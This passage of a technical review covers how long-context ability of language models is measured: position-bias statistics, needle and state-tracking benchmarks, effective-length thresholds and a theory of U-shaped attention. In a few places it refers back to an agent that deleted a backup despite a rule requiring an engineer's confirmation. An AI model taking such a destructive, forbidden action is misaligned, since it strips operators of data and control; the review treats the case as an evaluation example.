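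Li and colleagues published no error bars, so the 10% is only an assumption. If it is roughly right, the English gaps of the six largest models, between 2.1 and 2.8 points, are about what chance would produce. Qwen3-8B's 3.5 points would be inconclusive, and Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8 points almost certainly real. If *d* were 5%, the gap expected by chance would be 1.6 points, and if it were 20%, 3.3 points. The English data therefore support the claim that the smallest model has more position bias than the others, but they aren't enough to rank the others. The low point was repeatedly in the middle, which is better evidence of a small remaining bias because chance alone wouldn't produce that pattern in most models.

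The same problem affects the result for reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of only 2.1 points in English, so there was almost no gap for reasoning to remove. Its 6.3-point gap in Arabic is a better test of whether reasoning helps.

Averaging gaps over several languages, as Li and colleagues also do, doesn't remove the upward bias, because every gap in the average contains it. Averaging the accuracies at each position before taking the gap reduces it. The 2023 results are more reliable because their larger sample of 2,655 questions brings the standard error at one position down to about 1 point. Even Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 points is larger than the gap that independent samples would produce by chance one time in 20.

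### Testing for a real gap

Using the pairing requires keeping the result for every question at every position, because the published accuracies alone aren't enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by their differences on each question, and the same reasoning applies to two positions.

For two positions chosen in advance, such as the first and the middle, McNemar's test looks only at the questions whose result changes. Let *b* be the number that the model gets right only with the answer document first, and *c* the number it gets right only with the document in the middle. The test statistic is

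(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that of 500 questions, *b* = 40 and *c* = 20. The difference in accuracy is 20 questions, or 4 points, and the statistic is 400 / 60 = 6.7, which chance would produce about one time in 100. If overall accuracy is near 70% and the researcher treats the two runs as independent samples, the same 4 points have a standard error of 2.9 and look like noise.

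It isn't legitimate to look at five positions, pick the best and the worst, and then apply this test to them. Five positions form ten pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look significant by luck. Cochran's Q test compares all the positions at once:

*Q* = *k*(*k* − 1) Σ (*Xⱼ* − *M*)² / Σ *Rᵢ*(*k* − *Rᵢ*)

Here *k* is the number of positions, *Xⱼ* is the number of correct answers at position *j*, *M* is the average of the *Xⱼ*, and *Rᵢ* is the number of positions at which the model gets question *i* right. Questions that the model gets right at every position or wrong at every position add nothing to the denominator.

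Suppose a model gets 360, 345, 340, 345 and 360 of 500 questions right at the five positions, a U-shape with a gap of 4 points. It answers 300 questions correctly everywhere and 100 nowhere. Of the other 100, it gets 25 right at one position, 25 at two, 25 at three and 25 at four. The squared deviations from the average of 350 sum to 350, and the denominator is 25 × (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) = 500, so

*Q* = 5 × 4 × 350 / 500 = 14

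With five positions, the 5% threshold is 9.49, so the bias is statistically significant. However, the gap is smaller than the 4.8 points that independent samples would show on average if there were no bias.

A permutation test checks the position gap itself.

1. For each question, shuffle its five results (right or wrong) among the five positions.
2. Compute the position gap in the shuffled data.
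3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

In the example, that share would be a little under 5%. This is weaker evidence than *Q* gives, because the gap depends only on the two most extreme positions, while *Q* uses all five.

A significant result doesn't show how large the bias is, so researchers should also report an interval. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost at the End* for models that answer questions about images using retrieved text. They resampled the questions at random, keeping each question's results at the different positions together. On 496 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the right passage first and 28.6% with it last. The difference was 16.5 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 12.7 to 20.6. Treating the two runs as independent would have made the interval about 50% wider.

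Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their gaps. The gap was 6.05 points smaller for a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, with an interval from 2.01 to 10.28. That interval excludes zero, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was 2.02 points smaller for the 3-billion version, but the interval included zero. Showing that bias declines steadily with size requires testing the difference this way at each increase in size.

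Collecting more data per question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging out the randomness in a model's answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. When a model runs without randomness, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, repeating the same question should add little, and it would be more useful to test each question with several different sets of distractors.

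### Harder distractors and longer lists

The gaps in *Lost at the End* are much larger than those of Li and colleagues, even for similar models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost at least 16.1 points when the right passage moved from first to last among only ten, while the text-only Qwen3-8B had an English gap of 3.5 points with 20 documents. Images don't explain the difference, since removing them left the gap at least as large in all three combinations of model and dataset that the researchers checked. The difference more likely comes from the distractors, which in *Lost at the End* were the wrong passages that a strong search system had ranked highest. The questions also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation, but a small gap with random distractors doesn't guarantee a small gap with confusing ones.

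Accuracy also varied differently with position. It was high only for the first passage, and in five of six combinations it didn't rise again at the end.

This preference for early text appears to grow stronger when there are more competing answers. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked models to pick the correct answer from up to 160 candidates. In their position test on Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers placed later became harder to recover as the list grew. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text didn't reproduce the overall decline in accuracy, so length alone wasn't the cause. With 160 candidates, combining the model's choices over several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 points.

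*LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) found an extreme case in a task where models choose which materials to test next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries of a long list. DeepSeek-V4, from the same family, had a gap of 2.7 points in the 20-document probe. Choosing among many acceptable candidates differs from finding the one document with an answer, and a model may stop at an early candidate that seems good enough. But an agent's monitor often makes a similar choice when it decides which of several hundred actions to flag.

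### Position in inputs of 100,000 tokens and more

In long inputs, several experiments found that the advantage of the beginning disappears. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, placed short stories containing the evidence at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. They tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and varied the input from 6% to 100% of each window. Instead of one gap, they computed two differences:

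primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

When inputs filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy followed a U-shape, higher at the start and end than in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, leaving an advantage only for evidence at the end. *HELMET* (2024) had found much the same with six positions and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

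Veseli and colleagues asked questions with two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model finds the evidence in a fraction *f* of cases and guesses otherwise, its accuracy is (1 + *f*) / 2. When *f* falls by 20 percentage points, accuracy falls by only 10, so the real position effects may be about twice as large as the measured ones.

Their result also makes it uncertain what to expect from a million-token window. The 100,000-token record with the backup rule near its start would fill most of a 128,000-token window, and the early rule would be in the worst place. The same record would fill a tenth of a million-token window, where a U-shape would put the rule in one of the best places. Whether the larger window would help in this way depends on whether the change follows the share of the window filled, as Veseli and colleagues argue, or the absolute number of tokens. Only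 two of their six models had 128,000-token windows, and none had a larger one.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text based on Balzac's novels, at ten depths and ten input lengths, and asked 30 questions each time. Depth barely affected how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash (up to a million tokens) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (up to 128,000) repeated a fact. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 (up to 175,000) was less accurate in the middle than at either end, and its accuracy on inference questions fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

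These profiles average over all ten lengths, which could create a U-shape that doesn't exist at any single length. For example, a model that did best at the start of short inputs and at the end of long ones would look worst in the middle. Each combination of length and depth also rests on only 30 questions, divided among three skills, so small dips at one depth mean little. The flat profile of Gemini 2.5 Flash is more convincing because its overall accuracy on repeating facts was 98.4%, which leaves little room for a gap at any depth.

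Prompt wording also changed how accuracy varied with position. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told GPT-5-mini to say so if the answer wasn't in the text, its accuracy at repeating facts from full-length inputs fell from 89% to 72%. The failures clustered in the middle and later parts of long inputs, the opposite of a recency effect. Part of a position gap can therefore come from a model declining to answer.

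No single shape holds across these experiments, and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that the bias varies with the model, the length and the task. Researchers should therefore publish accuracy at every position, separately for each length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows how a shorter summary can mislead. Its toy models, trained on sequences of 96 tokens, did better at that length when the answer was near the start, but at 768 tokens they did better when it was near the end. At 768 tokens, the standard model's accuracy was about 21% for answers in the first tenth of the input and 42% for those in the last tenth. The difference between the two ends must pass through zero somewhere between those lengths, so a researcher who reported only that difference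 could mistake a changing preference for no preference.

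## Testing retrieval and reasoning as inputs grow

Position tests move the evidence within an input of fixed length. Length tests add text around the evidence and plot the model's accuracy against the number of tokens. Both measure how well the model uses its context. A model may reliably find a single sentence at a length where it can no longer follow a chain of six variable assignments, so a claim about long-context ability means little unless we know which test it is based on.

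### From one planted fact to graph search

The simplest length test is the needle in a haystack. A researcher inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) used essays by the investor Paul Graham as one haystack. One needle was the statement that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week, and the question was what the classmate's best writing advice had been. The needle and the question share several words, so a query from the question can match the needle's keys almost literally. Recent models get near-perfect scores on this kind of test.

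NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle share. In one item, the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need outside knowledge like this, so a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge instead of failed retrieval. Giving the model the same item in a short input first shows whether it has the knowledge.

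In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the input is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request more than once, such as for a poem about tapirs. This gives the model several near-identical candidates to choose from. At the end, it must return a particular one, such as the second tapir poem, with a given code in front of it. The model has to find the tapir poems and also work out which one came second.

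In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia explain that a response without the code scores zero. Any other response gets a text-similarity score of 2*M*/*T* from a standard Python function, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. The wrong poem therefore earns partial credit. A model that returned the right poem half the time and otherwise returned one with a similarity of 0.2 would score 60%.

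RULER has 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering. In the tracing and aggregation tasks, no single passage contains the answer. In a tracing item, for example, the lines "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through the text, and the model must name every variable that equals 12345. In an aggregation item, the model must find the most common words in a long list.

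OpenAI's GraphWalks gives the model a list of links between nodes with hexadecimal names and has it search outwards from one node. With shortened names, the list might contain 3f→a1, 3f→9c, a1→77 and 9c→e0. The nodes two links from 3f are 77 and e0. The model has to find the links from 3f first, because they determine which links it needs next.

A longer GraphWalks input contains a larger graph, which can also make the search harder. Suppose every node has three links. A search two links deep requires looking up the links of 4 nodes, and a search three links deep requires looking up the links of 13. If the model gets each lookup right 99% of the time, regardless of input length, it completes the two-link search 96% of the time and the three-link search 88% of the time. Hong and colleagues also object that it is hard to separate the effects of length and difficulty using GraphWalks scores.

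Sometimes the answer depends on whether something is missing from the text. AbsenceBench tests whether a model can recognise that a passage is missing, and Hong and colleagues report that accuracy on it also falls as inputs grow. The agent's deletion of a backup broke its rule only because the record contained no confirmation from an engineer. A needle test wouldn't show whether a model can establish that such a confirmation is missing.

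### Facts that change

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a test of changing facts in November 2026. Ai2's *StateBench* gives the model a sequence of updates to several variables and tests whether it knows their final values. It has four levels, named after classes in abstract algebra:

| Level | Permitted update | Everyday example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | A variable keeps its first value | A birth date | Find the original value |
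| Aperiodic | A new value replaces the old one | A thermostat setting | Find the latest value |
| Soluble | An update changes the current value | The score in a game | Carry every change forward |
| General finite | Variables copy or swap values | A ball under one of several moving cups | Follow values from one variable to another |

The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), describes how to make versions of one sequence for all four levels. Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 9, and the general version swaps them. The soluble version replaces the swap with *a* = *a* + 5, the aperiodic version with *a* = 9, and the r-trivial version with *a* = 4. The versions have the same number of variables and distinct values, and their updates are in the same positions, so a difference in accuracy between levels comes from the type of update.

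The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels. On the soluble and general levels, their performance fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or about 1 to 6% of a million-token window.

An agent's record contains facts of every type. The date of a backup stays fixed, and a configuration setting takes its latest value. Free disk space is a running total, and two servers may swap the roles of main copy and spare several times. To judge whether a deletion destroyed the only good copy, a reader may have to follow all the swaps. An agent that can run code could often compute the final state with a short program instead, but it would first have to extract the updates correctly.

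The harder levels are difficult partly because many updates affect the answer. One missed change makes a running total wrong, whereas a model tracking a value that is replaced each time needs only the latest update. If a model handles each update in a running total correctly 99.9% of the time and errors never cancel out, it gets the final value right 90% of the time after 100 updates, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000.

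Longer StateBench inputs also contain more updates, so the collapse between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens reflects both the greater length and the greater number of updates. Keeping the number of updates at 100 and adding irrelevant text between them would test length separately.

To check whether the harder levels resemble real work, the researchers counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter a program's final output. The count was low for r-trivial and aperiodic sequences and much higher for soluble and general ones. Counts for Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, clustered at both extremes, so ordinary code includes many cases in which a model can't skip most of the updates.

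Some of the difficulty comes from the type of network. The researchers trained small models directly on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic levels at the trained lengths, but their accuracy began to fall at roughly ten times the trained length with rotary position encodings, and immediately past the trained length with no position encoding. On the general level, transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the trained lengths.

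Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, stayed accurate at every length on the three easier levels. On the general level, its more flexible version stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. These models had only 275 million parameters and were trained only on this task. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two openly available 7-billion-parameter models trained on general text, performed at chance on the general level at every length. Olmo Hybrid did so even though it has Gated DeltaNet layers.

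The wording of the updates also mattered. The researchers wrote each sequence in six formats, including code, spreadsheet cells and the style of RULER. Some small models scored near the maximum on r-trivial items in the RULER style but near chance when the same items were written as spreadsheet cells. The published curves for the open models show the best result from the six formats, so they overstate how well a model would do in a format that wasn't chosen to suit it.

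### From a score curve to an effective length

A model's effective length is the longest input at which it still meets a stated score on a stated task. RULER sets the required score at 85.6%, which the older model Llama-2-7B achieved at 4,000 tokens. A fixed threshold makes models comparable but can rank them oddly. Suppose one model scores 86% at every length up to a million tokens, while another scores 99% up to 500,000 and 85% at a million. The first has twice the effective length, although the second is 13 points better up to 500,000 tokens and only one point worse at a million.

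RULER's usual score is an average over tasks, which can hide failure on one of them. A model that scores 100% on 12 tasks and 30% on the thirteenth averages 94.6%, well above the threshold, but an agent that depended on the thirteenth task would still fail most of the time.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured three tasks separately on Qwen3-8B. The model had to retrieve four planted strings, find the most common words, or track a variable through six dependent updates. Each combination of task and length had 30 trials:

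| Input length | Retrieval | Common words | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 16,000 tokens | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 28,000 tokens | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The number of tracking steps stayed at six, so longer chains can't explain the collapse. Verma also tested 8,000 tokens but left out the tracking result because two summaries of the data disagreed. Tracking therefore falls below an example threshold of 85% somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. Verma reports this range instead of interpolating a single value.

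The same data give different effective lengths under different thresholds:

| Task | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 85% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | At least 28,000 | At least 28,000 | At least 28,000 |
| Common words | At least 28,000 | At least 28,000 | Between 16,000 and 28,000 |
| Six-step tracking | At least 28,000 | Between 2,000 and 16,000 | Between 2,000 and 16,000 |

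"At least" is necessary because the tests stopped at 28,000 tokens. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, got all 30 tracking trials right at every length in the table. Their effective length on this task could be 30,000 tokens or several times that.

A faulty test can also produce a convincing curve. In an earlier version of the retrieval task, Qwen3-8B found all four needles in 25% of trials but all eight in 85%, even though finding more needles shouldn't be easier. Verma traced the result to the placement software, which put more of the needles near the end when there were eight, and discarded the experiment. If the placement had made the eight-needle task harder instead, the result would have looked normal and the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

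Available memory is a separate limit on input length. When Verma tried to run Qwen3-32B with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the software estimated that the available memory could hold only about 12,208. The model ran after Verma reduced the limit to 30,000 and let the software use more of the graphics processor's memory. The initial estimate applied only to that setup and did not measure how much text the model could use.

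### What 30 correct answers show

A perfect score on 30 trials is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, it gets all 30 right with probability *p*³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 0.05^(1/30) = 0.905

A model that is right 90.5% of the time would get a perfect score on 30 trials in about one experiment out of 20. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that accuracy exceeds about 90%. When there are no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible error rate, here 3/30, or 10%.

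Near a threshold, a single wrong answer can change whether a model passes. With 29 correct out of 30, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 85.1%, which is just above Verma's example threshold of 85% but below RULER's 85.6%. The 27 correct answers on common words at 28,000 tokens give a lower bound of 76%, so the true accuracy may be below both thresholds even though the observed 90% is above them.

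The failure in tracking is much more certain. Nine correct answers out of 30 are consistent with a true accuracy between about 15% and 49%, far below 85%. The rise from 9 to 10 correct answers between 16,000 and 28,000 tokens could easily be due to chance.

Showing that accuracy exceeds 99% takes 299 trials without an error. That is a lot of computation at a million tokens per trial, and testers tend to run fewer trials at the lengths they know least about. These calculations also assume independent trials. If all 30 questions use the same haystack, the results are weaker evidence about other texts than results from 30 separate haystacks would be.

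### Scores for current models

The start-up Subquadratic launched its Savant model on December 2, 2026. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a RULER score of 92.6% at 4 million tokens. By RULER's threshold, Savant's effective length would be at least 4 million tokens, about four times the context window of most leading models. But the score is an average over 13 tasks, so a model could reach it with perfect scores on 12 tasks and 4% on the other.

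RULER is also a fairly favourable test for Savant's design. To save computation, each position attends only to earlier positions that the model selects by their content. A planted string that repeats words from the question should be easy to select, but the importance of the backup rule may become clear only when the agent is about to delete something. NoLiMa or StateBench at the same length would be a harder test of this selection.

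Subquadratic also compares Savant with smaller or cheaper current models on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over several documents. These are averages of three attempts:

| Model | AA-LCR score |
|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.8% |
| Gemini Hydrogen | 72.3% |

The top two models are effectively tied. Even on a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 84% would have a standard error of 1.2 points, four times the difference between their scores. The table also gives only one score per model, so it can't show how much accuracy the models lose as inputs grow. A score of 84% could reflect no loss or a loss of 14 points, depending on whether the model scored 84% or 98% on short excerpts from the same documents.

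GPT-6 Luna scores 84.2% on AA-LCR but falls to chance on StateBench's two harder levels by 64,000 tokens. Questions about documents usually depend on a limited number of passages, while a running total can depend on every line. Someone choosing a model to check an agent's record would judge GPT-6 Luna very differently depending on which result they used.

Subquadratic reports that Savant scores 68% on LongBench v2, on inputs from 8,000 to 2 million tokens. We can't work out an effective length from this average either, because it combines short and long inputs. A model could average 68% by scoring about the same at every length, or by scoring 90% on the shortest inputs and near 40% on the longest.

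HELM Long Context, a 2025 leaderboard from Stanford, compares models under the same conditions on five tasks: two kinds of question answering from RULER, multiple-choice questions about whole novels, summaries of whole novels, and MRCR. The novels' main characters are renamed, which makes it harder for a model to answer from a book it memorised in training. The first version covered ten models from five organisations, with context windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens.

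All the inputs were much shorter than the largest of those windows. Mai and Attia capped them at 128,000 tokens but counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so the cap was 128,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 171,000 model tokens, less than 2% of a 10-million-token window. The leaderboard can therefore rank models at that length, but it doesn't show how they perform on millions of tokens.

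Each task has 100 items, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. Two models tested on separate samples would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models item by item, as with the position tests, can detect smaller differences.

### Separating length from difficulty

Hong and colleagues wanted to vary only the length of the input while holding difficulty constant. They tested 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the needle experiments, they kept each needle and its question fixed and tested eight haystack lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, but position made no notable difference.

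They also wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some only loosely related. They measured this similarity by converting the needles and questions to vectors with embedding models and computing the cosine similarity between each needle and its question. For the essays, the values ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. In short inputs, the stronger models could answer whichever of the eight needles was used, but accuracy fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. A test whose needle repeats the question's words therefore overstates how well models retrieve from long inputs.

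Distractors, which were sentences that nearly answered the question, made the decline worse. For example, a distractor might give a professor's best writing tip when the question asked for a classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to report that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A plain accuracy score counts both as failures, although a reviewer could act on a missing answer and might never notice a wrong one.

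Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the essays intact. Barenholtz's experiments had found that intact text makes the next token easier to predict, so coherence can help prediction while making a planted fact harder to find. Perhaps the needle stands out less because coherent text draws the model's attention away from it, but Hong and colleagues don't establish a mechanism. Since two haystacks of equal length can give different scores, any measured effect of length depends on the filler used.

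Another test, Latent List, supports the same conclusion. The model follows a fixed number of relevant operations on a Python list while the researchers add irrelevant code. Hong and colleagues report that adding operations that cancel each other out hurts accuracy more than adding print statements. Neither addition changes the correct answer, but a model can skip the print statements, while it has to work through the cancelling operations to learn that they don't matter.

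For a more realistic comparison, Hong and colleagues used 306 questions about chat histories from the LongMemEval test. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and shortened versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the short versions, including models that reasoned before answering. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that the chat history didn't contain two dates that were in it.

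This comparison shows how much irrelevant text in the input hurts performance in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short version also removes the need to search, any distractors and much of the uncertainty about whether an answer exists. The needle experiments have a milder form of the same problem, because every added essay brings more sentences that the model could confuse with the needle. Chroma, where Hong and colleagues work, sells software for retrieving relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that long inputs hurt performance. The company published its code, so others can check the results.

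### Length without distraction

To remove the distraction, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used short problems that models could already solve and inserted filler, either essays or blank spaces, between the information and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and a simple task of adding three of 50 listed numbers.

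In a separate run, the researchers had the models recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 points. The model could find the evidence, so this drop doesn't fit the most common explanation for long-context failures, which is that the model can't find it.

The recitation shows only that the model could retrieve the information when told to. Du and colleagues didn't ask for a recitation in the runs that measured accuracy, so the model may have retrieved the information less completely while solving the problem. "Perfect retrieval" therefore somewhat overstates the result.

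Blank spaces reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In one example, a model had to compute *x*₃ from *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, it correctly wrote that *x*₂ was 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of *x*₂ and couldn't answer.

The researchers then masked the filler from attention. The model could attend only to the original problem, but the information and the question were still 30,000 positions apart. Accuracy fell on every task:

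| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap of 30,000 | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, gap of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Irrelevant text can't have caused these losses, because none of it reached the model's calculations. The remaining difference is distance. Both models use rotary position embeddings, so the gap changes the angles between queries and keys. The gap is also very unnatural, since training would hardly ever include two passages separated by 30,000 empty positions. On programming, Llama's score fell by 50 points with masking but only 19.4 with visible spaces, which suggests that the unnatural gap caused some of the loss.

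In another version, Du and colleagues put the blank spaces at the start and kept the information directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral at 30,000 spaces. Because the distance between the information and the question no longer grew, the spaces themselves must have affected the calculation, for instance by taking up attention weight. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects, one from distance and one from the number of tokens the model attends to.

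The larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly, and it fell by 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple choice. Its 3.1-point fall in programming is five of the test's 164 problems, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on mathematics. In programming it lost 11 points with 7,500 blank tokens but only 1.8 with 30,000, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy falling steadily as the input grows.

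Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to be the exception. Its multiple-choice score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the model often declined to answer or answered in a form the scoring software couldn't read, so the drop isn't good evidence that its reasoning collapsed.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains the recitation but not the original text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, GPT-4o improved from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.2 points on that task and zero on an easier one.

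The improvement could come from the shorter prompt or from the recitation, which makes the model gather the information before it starts to reason. An experiment could separate the two by having the model recite the information and then answer with the long text still in place. The remedy also requires the model to identify what to recite. An agent about to free disk space would have to identify a rule about backups as relevant before it could copy the rule into a shorter prompt.

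The evidence for a pure length effect comes from older models. Du and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest models in *Context Rot* date from mid-2025. StateBench covers current models, but its longer inputs also require more steps. Outsiders can run the masking test only on open models, because it requires access to the attention calculation. The blank-space test only requires sending prompts, so anyone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could run it on those models.

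## Deciding whether the text, the model or the test limits the reach

A measurement can give a short reach for three reasons. The text may contain little distant information that helps, the model may fail to use what is there, or the test may be hard for reasons unrelated to distance. Each possibility has its own check:

- To check the text, run the same model on text that someone has built to need distant information. If its reach grows, ordinary text was the limit.
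- To check the model, run different models on the same text. If another model benefits from text further back, the first model's design or training was the limit.
- To check the test, ask the same question with the evidence placed nearby. If the model still fails, distance isn't the reason.

Barenholtz's power law suggests that text itself is mostly local, but it comes from two similar transformers that could share a weakness. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* compares more designs on the same text, a collection of simple generated stories. The designs include three kinds of transformer, a recurrent network and a model based on counting matching phrases. As the training data grew, the models' curves of loss against context length converged on the same curve, starting with the shortest contexts. Because such different designs share the diminishing benefit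 of longer context, it probably comes from the stories rather than the models.

The shared curve implies that the benefit per token falls with an exponent of about 1.33, or 1.27 on Wikipedia articles. Both are slightly steeper than the 1.18 from Barenholtz's log-probabilities. However, the convergence covers only a few tens of tokens. Over longer distances, models trained on the same data can differ widely, as Bertsch and colleagues' 26 models did on long-context tasks.

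### A U-shape before training

A transformer's design may favour some positions whatever the text contains. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives that a transformer favours the two ends of its input even before training. With random weights, queries and keys match equally well at every position, so position *i* spreads its attention evenly, giving a weight of 1/*i* to itself and to each earlier position.

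A text of four tokens is enough to see what follows. These are the shares of influence on the last position:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two attention layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two attention layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The second layer averages vectors that are already averages. Token 1 contributes to all four of these vectors and token 4 to only one, so the causal mask gives more weight to the start. Residual connections let each position keep part of its own vector, which gives more weight to the last token. In the third row, we assume that half of each layer's output comes from attention and half from the residual connection.

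For a long text, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the length, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With *H* attention layers and no residual connections, the influence at *x* is

(ln(1/*x*))ᴴ⁻¹ / (*H* − 1)!

This grows without limit towards the start. With residual connections, let *α* be the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. The last token receives an extra share of (1 − *α*)ᴴ, and the influence at every position becomes

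Σ C(*H*, *r*) *α*ʳ (1 − *α*)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln(1/*x*))ʳ⁻¹ / (*r* − 1)!

The sum runs from *r* = 1 to *H*, where *r* is the number of layers in which attention moves the information. Residual connections carry it through the other layers. C(*H*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose the *r* layers.

The formula puts the weakest point just before the last token (the third token in the four-token example) rather than in the middle. Every term in the sum either stays level or falls as *x* increases, so influence declines until that point and then jumps. Position tests often find that accuracy recovers over the last several documents, which a jump at a single token can't explain. Chowdhury reports that in a pretrained model the jump extended over the final 10 to 15% of the tokens, so training seems to have produced most of the right-hand side of the U.

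The size of the jump also depends heavily on *α*. In a 24-layer model, the last token's extra share is 8% if *α* is 0.1, but only 0.000006% if *α* is 0.5. The extreme suppression between the two ends, which Chowdhury calls a "factorial dead zone", comes from the formula without residual connections. With them, at *α* = 0.1, tokens just before the last one still have about 21% of an even share.

To test the theory, Chowdhury gave the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B random weights and measured the size of the gradient at each of 2,048 positions. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, which is easy to match when a curve falls across almost all positions, but a measure that also compares their sizes showed close agreement. Removing the rotary position code barely changed the profile.

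The pretrained version of the model kept the U-shape on 200 documents, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the built-in preference. But the fact that the shape persists doesn't show what causes it. If recent text is the most useful for prediction, training will lead the model to favour it regardless of the initial weights.

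Chowdhury states that gradient size does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. A trained model can put a high attention weight on one token in the middle of the context when that token's key matches the query, even if the average token there has little influence. This may explain why the larger models that Li and colleagues tested had gaps of only two or three points in English.

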